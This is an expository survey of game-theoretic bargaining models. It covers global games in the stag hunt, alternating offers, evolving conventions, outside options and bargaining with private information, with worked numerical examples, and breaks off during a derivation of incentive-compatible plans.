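He proves convergence for a simpler case in which both parties are risk-neutral and the errors are uniformly distributed. The buyer pays his own altered price and the seller receives hers. If the object is worth 100 dollars to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and errors can be as large as 10 dollars, the equations imply that the seller asks for 43.7 dollars and the buyer offers 56.3. They trade about 93 per cent of the time. With errors of at most 1 dollar, the seller asks for 49.0 and the buyer offers 51.0.

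This is the only equilibrium in which the parties trade, but equilibria without trade remain. If the seller asks for at least 110 dollars and the buyer offers minus 10 or less, neither can gain by changing their own price while the other's stays fixed. Binmore had earlier sketched a model with unbounded errors, in which every pair of prices has some chance of leading to a trade. He argued that its equilibria will probably approach the Nash solution as long as the error distributions are not "pathological".

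### Private errors about payoffs

In *Global games and equilibrium selection* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme studied a different kind of uncertainty, in which each player receives a private signal of the payoffs that contains a small error. The players therefore know the payoffs almost exactly, but neither knows precisely what the other has seen.

Van Damme illustrates the argument with the one-parameter stag hunt from the previous section, in which a player who hunts hare gets x, or x + 1 if the other player hunts stag. Before receiving their signals, the players consider all values of x between −1 and 4 equally likely.

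If player 1 thinks that player 2 will hunt stag with probability p, stag gives her 4p on average and hare gives her x + p. She prefers stag if 3p is greater than x. As before, stag is always better if x is below 0, and hare is always better if x is above 3. If x is between 0 and 3 and the players know it exactly, both equilibria exist.

Private errors remove this multiplicity step by step:

1. A player whose signal is below 0 hunts stag, because it is the better choice whatever the other does.
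2. Suppose player 1's signal is exactly 0. Player 2's signal is equally likely to be above or below hers, so there is at least a 50 per cent chance that he will hunt stag. Since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 is well above 0, she strictly prefers stag, and still does so if her signal is slightly higher.
3. Player 2 can work this out, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The range of signals at which both players hunt stag therefore grows, which makes stag the better choice at still higher signals.
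4. The same reasoning starts from signals above 3 and extends the range for hare downwards.

The table shows how quickly the ranges grow if each error is equally likely to be anything between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Rounds of reasoning | Hunt stag at signals below | Hunt hare at signals above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 2.64 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 2.16 |
| 20 | 1.17 | 1.83 |
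| Limit | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The ranges meet at 1.5. A player with that signal thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, and is therefore indifferent between the two. Both hunt stag below 1.5 and hare above it, which is also how risk dominance divides these games.

At x = 2, players who knew the exact payoffs could reasonably both hunt stag. With private errors, player 1 may be sure that x is close to 2 and that player 2's signal is no higher than 2.2. But if player 2 saw 2.2, he would have to allow for the possibility that player 1 saw 2.4. After a few more such steps, the players have to consider signals above 3, at which hunting stag makes no sense. Each player knows a lot about the payoffs, but they are not common knowledge, which would require that both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

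Carlsson and van Damme's general result covers two-by-two games, including those in which the players' positions differ. If the players have different cut-offs, player 1 at her cut-off assigns some probability to player 2's signal being below his, and player 2 at his cut-off does the same for her signal. When the errors are small, these two probabilities add up to 1. The break-even probabilities at the cut-offs must therefore also add up to 1, which is the point where risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other. This result justifies using the product of deviation losses without relying on Harsanyi and Selten's axioms.

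The argument still requires a great deal of reasoning from the players. Smaller errors leave the cut-off at 1.5 but increase the number of rounds needed to reach it. If errors were at most 0.001, each round would extend a range by less than 0.002, and reaching 1.5 from 0 would take more than 750 rounds. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau, whose story inspired the stag hunt, attributed much less rationality to his hunters. The hunters abandon the stag as soon as a hare comes within reach, without thinking about the next day.

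### Three players and more

With more than two players, global games can select a different equilibrium from Harsanyi and Selten's theory. In the joint project described earlier, each player gets 1 only if everyone joins. With three players and a safe amount of 0.35, Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the project, because 0.35 is below its threshold of 0.38.

In the global game, each player receives a noisy signal of the safe amount and joins if the signal is low enough. If a player's signal is exactly at the cut-off, both of the others join only if her signal is the highest of the three. Her error is equally likely to be the lowest, the middle or the highest, so the probability that both join is one third. This is less than 0.35, so every player with a signal near 0.35 takes the safe amount.

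The table compares the highest safe amounts at which different theories still select the project.

| Players | Risk dominance | Global game | Resistance dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

Van Damme points out that the global-game answer also maximises the game's potential, a single number that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. If the safe amount is 0.35 and the players join one at a time, the first two each lose 0.35 and the third gains 0.65. The potential is therefore 0.05 lower when all three join than when none do.

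For more than two players, Van Damme and Carlsson proved the result only when all errors follow the same distribution and the safe amount is initially equally likely to take any value in a wide range. They left open how far it holds under other assumptions.

### Information that players share

The contagion argument requires the players' signals to be related. Van Damme and Carlsson show this with a stag hunt in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare. If each of three hunters has a 1 per cent chance, a hunter who has not met a hare can be 98 per cent sure that the other two have not either. Hunting the stag together is then an equilibrium even if the safe alternative has a payoff of 0.9, but so is giving up the stag. Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that small independent disturbances generally do not eliminate any equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the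 right kind of noise depends on the situation, and Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz later showed how widely the selected outcome can vary with the noise.

Public information can also restore multiple equilibria. Suppose that both players in the one-parameter stag hunt read a report that x is 2. The report and their private signals are equally accurate, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. If player 1's private signal is 2.2, her best estimate of both x and player 2's signal is 2.1, and she thinks there is a 79 per cent chance that his signal is below hers. If he hunts stag at all signals below 2.2, she should too, since her expected payoff from stag is 3 × 0.79 = 2.4 and her expected payoff from hare is 2.1. Without the report, she would have put the chance at 50 per cent and hunted hare, since stag would have had an expected payoff of 1.5 and hare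 2.2.

The report therefore stops the range of signals at which players hunt hare from spreading downwards. Hunting stag at nearly every signal the players are likely to see is again an equilibrium, but so is hunting hare at nearly every such signal. If the private signals become accurate enough while the report's accuracy stays the same, the cut-off is unique again.

Sharing information can cause difficulties even without a public announcement. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015) lets players pass their signals to each other imperfectly, and finds that the usual equilibrium, in which each player acts on a simple cut-off, does not exist even in a simple game. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022), followers see what a leader does before they choose. If their own signals are accurate enough, they can have several equilibria after the leader invests. One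 of these cannot be part of a cut-off equilibrium of the whole game, so considering the leader's incentives removes some of the ambiguity.

The experimental evidence on private information is mixed. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites experiments as strong support for selection by global games. But *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* quotes a study that found "only small differences in behavior" between sessions with common and private information. If the contagion argument explained how people choose, removing the private errors should have changed behavior more.

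### A continuum of demands

The contagion argument is hard to apply directly to the Nash demand game because it requires some signals at which one action is best whatever the other player does. In the stag hunt, very low and very high values of x provide such signals. In the demand game, the best reply is to ask for whatever the other player leaves, whether there are 50 or 200 dollars to divide, so learning the amount does not make any positive demand best against every demand by the other player.

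David Frankel, Stephen Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the method in 2003 to games with many players and actions. The extension is for games with strategic complementarities, in which higher actions by others make a higher action more attractive (*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*). Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, presents their model with a finite, ordered list of actions for each player.

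The demand game does not meet this condition, even if we count a smaller demand by player 2 as a higher action. Suppose player 1 can demand either 50 or 60 dollars. If player 2 leaves her 40, both demands fail, so her choice makes no difference. If he leaves her 50, asking for 60 costs her 50 dollars, and if he leaves her 60, it gains her 10. As he leaves more, the higher demand therefore becomes less attractive before it becomes more attractive. Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018) use p-dominance to study selection in games with strategic substitutes as well as complements. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is best whenever the player believes with probability at least p that the others will play their parts. Neither extension gives the demand game the extreme signals from which contagion could start.

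Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* applies global games to a later and simpler choice in bargaining, whether to back down after making incompatible demands. Two players demand shares of a fixed sum. If the demands are incompatible, each player either insists or pays a cost to accept the other's offer. The players learn this cost after making their demands but before deciding whether to back down. The information structure of a global game makes this second stage tractable, and Dutta shows that disagreement never occurs in equilibrium if both players face the same cost. The noise helps to settle who backs down when two particular demands clash, which is what Zeuthen's rule was meant to explain.

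## Alternating offers, evolving conventions, and how far the methods agree

Players in the demand game have one chance to agree, and they get nothing if their demands are incompatible. Real bargainers can usually try again. Two people may exchange offers until one of them accepts, or many pairs may bargain one after another, each guided by what earlier pairs did. Economists have modelled both situations, and the Nash solution often emerges in both.

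### Alternating offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two players who take turns proposing a division. Player 1 makes the first offer. If player 2 refuses it, he makes his own offer one round later, and they can continue without limit. Delay makes an agreement less valuable to both players. In the version used here, each player multiplies the utility of an agreement by a discount factor δ for every round that passes. If δ is 0.9, player 1 values 100 dollars in the next round as much as 90 dollars now.

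Nash equilibrium alone still rules out very little. If player 1 insists on 95 dollars in every round, player 2 can do no better than accept 5. But player 1's threat to hold out for 95 is not credible. If player 2 refused and offered her 94, she would rather take it than wait a round for 95, which is worth only 85.5 to her now. Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that they could reach, including the parts that follow an unexpected offer.

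In the 100-dollar example, only one division survives this test. Let x be the amount player 1 asks for when she proposes, and y the amount player 2 offers her when he proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other willing to accept instead of waiting:

- y = δx
- √(100 − x) = δ√(100 − y)

Solving these equations gives x = 100(1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³).

| Discount factor | Player 1 asks for | Player 2 offers her |
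|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.7 | 42.9 |
| 0.9 | 70.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.99 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Limit | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The players agree in the first round, so player 1 gets the amount in the middle column. Her advantage from moving first disappears as δ approaches 1, which happens when the rounds become very short.

In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues give Avner Shaked and John Sutton's short proof of uniqueness. To follow the argument for δ = 0.9, let m be the least that player 1 can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when she proposes.

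1. When player 2 proposes, she can refuse and get at least m in the next round, which is worth 0.9m now. He therefore keeps at most 100 − 0.9m.
2. When she proposes, he can hope for at most that amount in the next round. With his square-root utility, a delayed dollar is worth 81 cents now, so he accepts any offer above 0.81 × (100 − 0.9m).
3. She can therefore keep at least 100 − 0.81 × (100 − 0.9m), or 19 + 0.729m.

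So m is at least 19 + 0.729m, which means m is at least 70.1. The same steps show that the most she can get is at most 70.1. We can also apply the formula repeatedly. If we know only that she gets between 0 and 100 dollars, the first application narrows the range to between 19 and 91.9, and the second narrows it to between 32.9 and 86.0.

The limit is the Nash solution because, as Vartiainen shows, the two players' proposals always have the same Nash product. At δ = 0.9 it is 383.3 for both. The product rises to a single peak and then falls, so one proposal lies on each side of the peak. As the rounds become shorter, both proposals converge to it.

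### Impatience and the risk of breakdown

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, found this limit in two versions of the game. In the first, the players dislike delay. In the second, they are indifferent to it, but each refusal carries a small risk of ending the talks for good. A 10 per cent risk of breakdown has the same effect on the equations as a discount factor of 0.9.

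Player 2's square-root utility means different things in the two versions. In the breakdown version it describes his attitude to risk, as in the original example. In the delay version nobody faces a lottery, so attitudes to risk cannot matter, and the square root instead affects how fast he discounts money. A player with square-root utility and a discount factor of 0.9 makes the same choices between earlier and later sums of money as a player whose utility equals the sum received and whose discount factor is 0.81. Player 2 therefore discounts money twice as fast as player 1, which is why he gets only 33.3 dollars in the delay version. If he disliked risk but discounted money at her rate, they would divide the 100 dollars equally in the limit.

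Differences in patience lead to a weighted Nash solution, with weights inversely proportional to the players' discount rates. In the 100-dollar example, player 1 gets 80 dollars if her rate is half of player 2's and 50 if it is twice his. The rules for making proposals can have the same effect. Okada, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in General n-Person Cooperative Games*, has the proposer drawn at random in each round and finds that the weights depend on the players' probabilities of being drawn. Player 1 would also get 80 dollars if she were twice as likely as player 2 to be the proposer.

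A fixed cost per round changes the result much more. Suppose both players value money at face value and player 1 proposes first. If each round costs her 1 dollar and him 2, she gets all 100 dollars. If the costs are reversed, she gets only 1 dollar. If they are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they agree. Discounting pulls the players towards a compromise because delay costs more for whoever expects the larger share, whereas a fixed cost is the same whatever the share, so the player with the lower cost can always outlast the other.

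Rubinstein's uniqueness result also depends on how finely the money can be divided. Suppose the players can divide the 100 dollars only into whole dollars, both value money at face value, and their common discount factor is above 0.99. Every division is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because waiting one round costs less than a dollar, and a player may prefer waiting to conceding even one dollar. Binmore and colleagues think this is rarely a problem in practice, because bargainers usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than lengths of delay.

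Shaked found that with three players, any division can be an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If a player asks for more than expected, the others start to expect an agreement that gives everything to a player who had been due less than half, so that player refuses the first player's offer. The equilibrium is unique if we consider only strategies that ignore the history of the talks. But Binmore and colleagues find this restriction hard to justify even for two players, because a player would have to expect a 50–50 offer in the next round from an opponent who had demanded 60–40 in every round so far.

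The players may also have decisions to make while they disagree, as when a union decides each week whether to strike. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let a separate game determine the players' payoffs in each period without agreement, and find that many equilibria can again exist.

### Conventions that evolve

Alternating offers require the players to reason about every possible continuation of the talks. In 1993 Peyton Young proposed a bargaining model that requires much less reasoning. Suppose landlords have player 1's utility function, tenants have player 2's, and one landlord and one tenant play the demand game for 100 dollars each period. Each looks at a random sample of the other side's recent demands and chooses the best reply to that sample. Occasionally someone demands an arbitrary amount by mistake.

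Without errors, any division can become a convention. If landlords and tenants have always demanded 50 each, every sample supports the same demands. Errors can eventually make a convention collapse. Young asked which conventions people would follow almost all the time in the long run if errors were very rare. These are the stochastically stable conventions, and we can find them by counting the errors needed to leave each one.

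Take the 50–50 convention, with demands in whole dollars. Suppose a few landlords demand 51 by mistake, and a tenant's sample contains some of these demands. If he demands 50, he gets nothing whenever he meets a landlord who demands 51. If he demands 49, he always succeeds. He gives up the dollar if the share of errors in his sample is at least

(√50 − √49)/√50 = 1.01 per cent.

If enough tenants happen to draw samples like this, their lower demands enter the record, landlords respond by demanding 51, and a 51–49 convention replaces the old one without any further errors. The convention can also shift the other way if tenants demand 51 by mistake, but a landlord gives up a dollar only if errors make up at least 1/50, or 2 per cent, of her sample, so the tenants are the weaker side.

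At 80–20, landlords give way when errors make up 1.25 per cent of their sample, while tenants do so only at 2.53 per cent. At 67–33 the thresholds are nearly equal, at 1.49 and 1.53 per cent. No other whole-dollar convention requires as large a share of errors to upset it.

The 67–33 convention is hard to leave, and the easiest way out of every other convention leads one dollar closer to it. The second fact matters because a convention that is hard to leave could also be hard to reach. With samples of 10,000 demands, it takes 101 errors to leave the 50–50 convention, 149 to leave 66–34 and 150 to leave 67–33. Each extra error multiplies the probability of leaving by roughly the error rate, so as that rate approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time at 67–33. With smaller units of money and large enough samples, the stable convention approaches the Nash solution.

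In Young's model, the share of errors needed to make a player give up a dollar is Zeuthen's risk limit for that dollar, although players never calculate the other side's limit.

The result depends on sample size. With samples of 1,000 demands, every convention from 65–35 to 71–29 takes 15 errors to leave, so counting errors does not distinguish between them. With samples of only 100, every convention from 50–50 to 99–1 takes two errors to leave. If landlords had samples twice as large as the tenants', it would take twice as many errors to move them, and they would get about 80 dollars. If leaving a convention takes 150 errors in the same direction and errors are rare, people may follow whichever convention they started with for longer than an observer could study.

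### The kind of error matters

Young's *Conventional Contracts* (1998) applies a similar learning process to customary contracts, which each side expects the other to insist on because they are customary. Both sides get nothing unless they name the same contract, as in the unanimity game. Risk dominance selects the Nash solution in that game, but Young's process leads approximately to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

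This is because a landlord can now respond to errors that are very generous to her. Suppose the convention gives her x dollars and some tenants mistakenly name a contract that gives her z. She does better by naming that contract if the share of errors in her sample is at least x/(x + z). This share is smallest when z is as large as possible, so her best possible payoff determines how easily she abandons the convention. The same applies to the tenant. The convention that is hardest to upset therefore gives both sides about the same fraction of their best possible payoff, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does.

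But a tenant seems unlikely to ask by mistake for a contract that leaves him with almost nothing. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2009) assume that people deviate from a convention only to try to get more for themselves. Tenants and landlords then deviate only by naming contracts that favor their own side, and the easiest way to upset a convention is for one side to press for one extra dollar. With this change, the contract game leads to the Nash solution.

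The table shows the smallest share of errors in a sample that can upset each of four conventions. In each column, the convention with the highest share is the stable one.

| Landlord–tenant convention | Demand game | Contract game, any error | Contract game, errors in one's own favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 1.01% | 33.6% | 50.25% |
| 62–38 | 1.32% | 38.3% | 50.33% |
| 67–33 | 1.49% | 36.6% | 50.38% |
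| 80–20 | 1.25% | 31.0% | 50.31% |

The differences in the last column are tiny. With samples of 1,000, there would be 503 errors at 50–50 and 504 at each of the other conventions, so only far larger samples could distinguish the Nash solution from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

These models also assume that an error costing a dollar is no more likely than one costing everything. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* (Hwang, Lim and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the logit rule, under which an error becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. Counting the earlier results, four assumptions about errors each lead to a different solution.

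| | Errors in any direction | Errors in one's own favour |
|---|---|---|
| All errors equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Nash solution |
| Costly errors less likely | A new "logit" solution | Egalitarian solution |

The egalitarian solution gives both players the same gain in utility. A simplified count shows why this solution arises. When people err only in their own favour, about half of one side must err to upset a convention in the contract game, and each person who errs gives up all the utility the convention provides. A convention is therefore most vulnerable to errors by the side that gets less utility, and the most stable convention gives that side as much as possible.

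In the 100-dollar example, this means 9.5 dollars for player 1 and 90.5 for player 2, because √90.5 is about 9.5. But if we multiply player 2's utility by 10, which does not change his preferences, player 1's share rises to 61.8 dollars. Vartiainen considers the egalitarian solution hard to justify on behavioural grounds because it depends on the scale of utility. The logit model avoids this objection only if the units of utility measure how carefully people choose, because it assumes that losing one unit discourages errors equally in both populations.

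The demand game gives different results again. In *Positive feedback in coordination games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) report that the ordinary logit rule leads to the Nash solution there, while the version with errors only in one's own favour leads to a more equal division. Under the ordinary rule, a landlord or tenant can mistakenly ask for slightly too little, which loses them little because the demands remain compatible. Some of the steps from equal division to the Nash solution come from such mistakes by the side that loses from the change. If people err only in their own favour, those steps have to come from the side that gains, which makes them less likely.

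In *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models*, Binmore, Samuelson and Young (2003) found different sufficient conditions for stability under two processes in which players adjust to best replies. So an evolutionary argument for the Nash solution needs evidence about how people learn and make mistakes, as well as a description of the game.

### Outside options

So far, neither player has had an alternative to agreement. Suppose now that player 1 can get 36 dollars from someone else, while player 2 still has no alternative. To isolate the effect of player 1's option, let each player's utility equal the dollars they receive, so that without the option the main methods would all select equal division. The table also shows the results if the option is worth 20 or 60 dollars.

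| Value of player 1's option | Nash solution with the option as her disagreement payoff | Harsanyi–Selten solution | Alternating offers with an option to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 | 68 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 77.5 | 60 |

The Nash solution first gives player 1 her 36 dollars and then divides the remaining 64 equally. In alternating offers, the option matters only if it is worth more than she would get by continuing to bargain. If δ is 0.9, she can refuse an offer and expect 52.6 dollars in the next round, which is worth 47.4 now. Leaving for 36 would make her worse off, so player 2 can ignore her threat to leave. If the option were worth 60, the threat would be credible, and he would have to match it. Binmore and colleagues attribute this result to Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1988).

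The Harsanyi–Selten solution lies between the other two. Van Damme gives the formula for dividing one dollar: player 1 gets the square root of her option's value, or half a dollar if that is more. We can make sense of the square root by imagining that player 2 chooses how much to offer her. If he offers a share s and her option is worth α, she should stay only if she thinks the chance of agreement is at least α/s. If all beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, she stays with probability 1 − α/s. His expected share, (1 − s)(1 − α/s), is highest when s = √α. If her option is worth 36 cents, for example, he offers her 60 cents because she might doubt that they will agree, although 36 cents would be enough if she were certain.

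Binmore and colleagues find it worrying that the two theories reach such different conclusions, though they note that the underlying games are not strictly comparable. In Harsanyi and Selten's game, the players must name the same agreement and a mismatch ends the bargaining, whereas in alternating offers, player 1 can hear another proposal before she decides to leave.

The order of these events matters. If a player can leave only after refusing an offer, the other always has a last chance to make a better one. Shaked showed that there can be several equilibria if a player can instead leave as soon as the other refuses his offer. For example, a player bargaining by telephone may threaten to hang up if his offer is refused, and the equilibria differ in whether the other player believes the threat.

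Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment published in 1989. The agreements were closer to the alternating-offers prediction than to the Nash solution with the outside option as the disagreement payoff. This is good evidence against always adding the value of an outside option to a player's share. It is weaker evidence that people reason as Rubinstein's model assumes. The model predicts roughly equal division when the outside option is small, but people may divide money equally for other reasons.

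The correct division therefore depends on the source of the 36 dollars as well as the amount. If player 1 receives it only when an outside event ends the talks, it is a breakdown payoff. The 68–32 division is then correct in the limit if the players fear breakdown and do not mind delay. If they mind delay as well, the disagreement payoff lies between the breakdown payoff and zero. For example, if the probability of breakdown in any short period equals the players' common discount rate for that period, the formula in Binmore and colleagues gives player 1 a disagreement payoff of 18 dollars and a share of 59 dollars.

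By this reasoning, the disagreement payoffs in wage negotiations should be what the two sides receive during a strike. The wage workers could earn elsewhere sets only a minimum for the negotiated wage. Binmore and colleagues point out that economists commonly use the outside wage as the disagreement payoff in the Nash formula, which would exaggerate its influence.

A player may also be able to change the disagreement point. In 1953 Nash added a stage to the demand game where each player commits to a threat, to be carried out if they fail to agree. Suppose player 1 can threaten an action that would cost her 5 dollars and player 2 20 dollars. If both value money at face value and he has no threat of his own, her share under the Nash solution rises from 50 to 57.5 dollars. She gains because the threat would hurt him more than her, but it works only if she is bound to carry it out.

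Evolutionary models do not settle the question either. Robles (2023), in *Evolution, Investment, and Bargaining*, studies pairs who invest in a relationship before they bargain and lose the investment if they leave for a new partner. In contrast with earlier studies, he finds that people whose investments cost more receive a smaller share of the gross surplus.

### Why so many methods agree

The table compares the main methods in the original 100-dollar example, in which neither player has an outside option.

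| Method | Key assumption | Player 1's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Zeuthen's rule | The player with the lower risk limit makes a small concession | 66.7 |
| Risk dominance | Players compare two efficient agreements at a time | 66.7 |
| Nash's smoothing | Both see the same small risk that their demands will fail | 66.7 |
| Alternating offers | Equal discount factors or a shared risk of breakdown, and short rounds | 66.7 |
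| Evolving demands | Equal samples, and all errors equally likely | 66.7 |
| Evolving contracts | People err only in their own favour, whatever the cost | 66.7 |
| Evolving contracts | All errors equally likely | 61.8 |
| Evolving contracts | People err only in their own favour, and costly errors are less likely | 9.5 |

Nash thought it "rather significant" that his axioms and his demand game led to the same solution. Serrano (2004) quotes this remark in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* to support looking for more such connections. The Nash program is the effort to derive axiomatic solutions from explicit models of bargaining. Agreement between six methods is weaker support than it appears because they share much of their reasoning.

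At the Nash solution, as in the smoothing argument, another dollar would add the same proportion to each player's utility gain, about 1.5 per cent. Most of the methods arrive at this condition because they compare a small gain with the risk of losing everything:

- Under Zeuthen's rule, the proportion is the risk of breakdown that a player would accept to avoid conceding the dollar.
- In Nash's smoothed game, it is the extra risk of failure that would make asking for the dollar not worthwhile.
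- In alternating offers, the difference between the two proposals represents the same proportional loss for both players, and it equals the cost of waiting one round.
- In Young's demand game, it is the share of errors that makes people give up the dollar.

Rasmusen describes a similar intuition in his model, that the player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

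There is a more general reason to expect this result. A method that considers only small changes to an agreement can use each player's utility gain and the amount that another dollar would add to it. The units of utility are arbitrary, so neither number is meaningful alone, but their ratio does not depend on the units. If the method treats the players alike, it will select the agreement at which the players' ratios are equal, which is the Nash solution. Treating the players alike corresponds to Nash's symmetry axiom, and not depending on the units corresponds to scale invariance. Considering only small changes largely replaces a third axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, because distant agreements cannot influence the result.

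Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, defends the independence axiom in a related way. He considers games in which the players' strategies stay the same when some agreements become unavailable, and disagreement replaces any outcome that is no longer possible. The old equilibrium remains an equilibrium, so if there is always exactly one, the solution must satisfy independence. The axiom then describes how a kind of bargaining works, so we need not treat it as a principle of collective rationality.

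Each exception violates at least one of these requirements. In Young's contract game, people respond to errors that would give them almost everything, so agreements far from the current one affect the result. When people are less likely to make errors that would lose them more, the result can depend on the units of utility. Outside options change the point from which we measure gains.

A bargaining procedure can also be designed to reach a different solution. In a game designed by Hervé Moulin, the players first bid probabilities for the right to make the opening proposal. The other player can refuse it and make a counterproposal, but an accepted counterproposal takes effect only with a probability equal to the winning bid. Suppose player 1 wins the 100-dollar example with a bid of 61.8 per cent. Player 2 could refuse her offer and ask for everything, which would give him 61.8 per cent of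 his highest utility on average. She must offer him the same utility, and so keeps 61.8 dollars, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Binmore considers the rules unnatural and asks who would organise such a game or enforce its rules. He concludes that no single bargaining solution is right for every procedure.

Serrano gives an extreme example of how little such a derivation can prove. Suppose the players get a particular solution if they all agree to it and something bad otherwise. This procedure works for any solution, so it gives no reason to expect that one. The models in the table are more informative because their rules do not include the Nash product. Serrano is still reluctant to call such models "foundations", because their results often change with the details of the procedure.

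Each model also assumes that the players are equal in some respect, and the methods agree on 66.7 dollars only under that assumption. Depending on the model, player 1's share rises to 80 dollars if she is twice as confident as player 2, discounts the future at half his rate, is twice as likely to propose, or has samples twice as large. The utilities and the disagreement point do not determine any of these quantities.

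## Bargaining when each side has private information

All the methods compared so far assume that the players know each other's utility functions and disagreement payoffs. But a buyer rarely knows how little a seller would accept, and a union may not know how long an employer could survive a strike. Global games also include private information, but the errors in the players' signals shrink to zero. In most negotiations the uncertainty remains, and each side may have a reason to mislead the other.

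### Types and truthful reports

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, developed the standard way to model games in which players have private information. Each player has a type, which represents everything the player privately knows. In the usual version, chance draws the types from a probability distribution that both players know, called the common prior. Each player learns his or her own type and uses the prior to form beliefs about the other's. A strategy specifies what each possible type of a player would do, and in equilibrium no type can gain by deviating.

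A player who would gain by posing as another type will try to do so. A plan that assigns an outcome to each pair of types is incentive compatible if every type does best by reporting truthfully when the other player does too. Roger Myerson showed in 1979 that for every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure, some incentive-compatible plan gives the same results. We can therefore study these plans without listing every possible procedure.

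### A continuum of equilibria in the double auction

In a sealed-bid double auction, a buyer and a seller each submit a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose each values the object at between 0 and 100 dollars, with all values equally likely and the two values independent.

In one equilibrium, all trade happens at a price of 50 dollars. The seller asks for 50 if the object is worth less than that to her, and for 100 otherwise. The buyer bids 50 if it is worth more than that to him, and 0 otherwise. A seller who asks for slightly more than 50 never sells, and one who asks for slightly less sells to the same buyers at a lower price. The same argument works for any other price between 0 and 100.

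Wolfgang Leininger, Peter Linhart and Roy Radner showed in 1989 that this auction has a continuum of equilibria, including many in which the bids vary smoothly with the players' values. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had earlier found one in which the players trade whenever the object is worth at least 25 dollars more to the buyer than to the seller.

| | Chance of trade | Average total gain (dollars) |
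|---|---|---|
| Single price of 90 | 9% | 4.5 |
| Single price of 50 | 25% | 12.5 |
| Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium | 28% | 14.1 |
| Trade whenever the buyer values the object more | 50% | 16.7 |

In the demand game with known payoffs, the strict equilibria differ only in how the players divide the money, but with private information they also differ in how much of the possible gains from trade the players lose. Payoff dominance still cannot rank these equilibria if the comparison must hold for every type, because a seller who values the object at 80 dollars can profitably sell at a price of 90 but not at 50.

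No equilibrium achieves the result in the last row. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when trade is sometimes inefficient, no incentive-compatible plan can always produce the efficient result and leave every type at least as well off as without trade. In this example, a buyer with value v could claim that his value is v − 1 and get the terms meant for that type, plus an extra dollar of value whenever they traded. To keep him truthful, each extra dollar of value must raise his expected gain by one dollar times his chance of trading. Under efficient trade that chance is v/100, so a buyer with a value of 60 must expect to gain at least 60²/200 = 18 dollars. This minimum averages 16.7 dollars over all buyers, and the same argument gives 16.7 for sellers. Keeping both sides truthful would therefore require average gains totaling at least 33.3 dollars, but efficient trade creates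 an average of only 16.7.

### The generalised Nash product

Harsanyi and Selten extended Nash's theory to private information well before their general theory of equilibrium selection. *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972) begins with a non-cooperative bargaining game and considers the payoffs in its strict equilibria, together with lotteries over them. Axioms then select a single point, the one that maximises

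the product, over all types of both players, of (that type's expected gain)^(that type's probability).

If each player has only one type, this is the ordinary Nash product.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, sets out the axioms. Most adapt Nash's axioms to types, and one requires that no type does worse than under disagreement. Two others are new:

- **Splitting types.** If we replace one type with two copies that differ only in name, and divide its probability between them, each copy gets what the original got.
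- **Mixing probabilities.** If two problems differ only in the probabilities of the types and have the same solution, any average of the two probability distributions also has that solution.

The splitting axiom helps explain the exponents. If we split a type with probability 0.6 and gain g into two copies with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, the product contains g^0.2 × g^0.4, which is still g^0.6. Without exponents, splitting the type would count its gain twice.

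Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* illustrates the solution with an example. Player 1 owns an object that player 2 may buy. With probability 0.4 the object's quality is high, and it is worth $5 to player 1 and $10 to player 2. Otherwise its quality is low, and it is worth nothing to player 1 and $5 to player 2. Only player 1 knows the quality, and player 2 cannot check it.

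Trade always creates a gain of 5 dollars here, and a fixed price between 5 and 7 dollars would guarantee trade, since the object is worth 7 to the buyer on average. If the players could agree before the seller learned the quality, a price of 4.50 would give each of them an average gain of 2.50. But a seller who already knows the quality is high would refuse that price, so a solution has to account for each type separately.

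A plan can reward high quality more generously only if trade becomes less likely after the seller claims it. Otherwise a seller with a low-quality object would claim it too. Let h and l be the gains of the high-quality and low-quality seller, and b the buyer's gain. The best incentive-compatible plans satisfy

b + 0.8h + 0.2l = 3.

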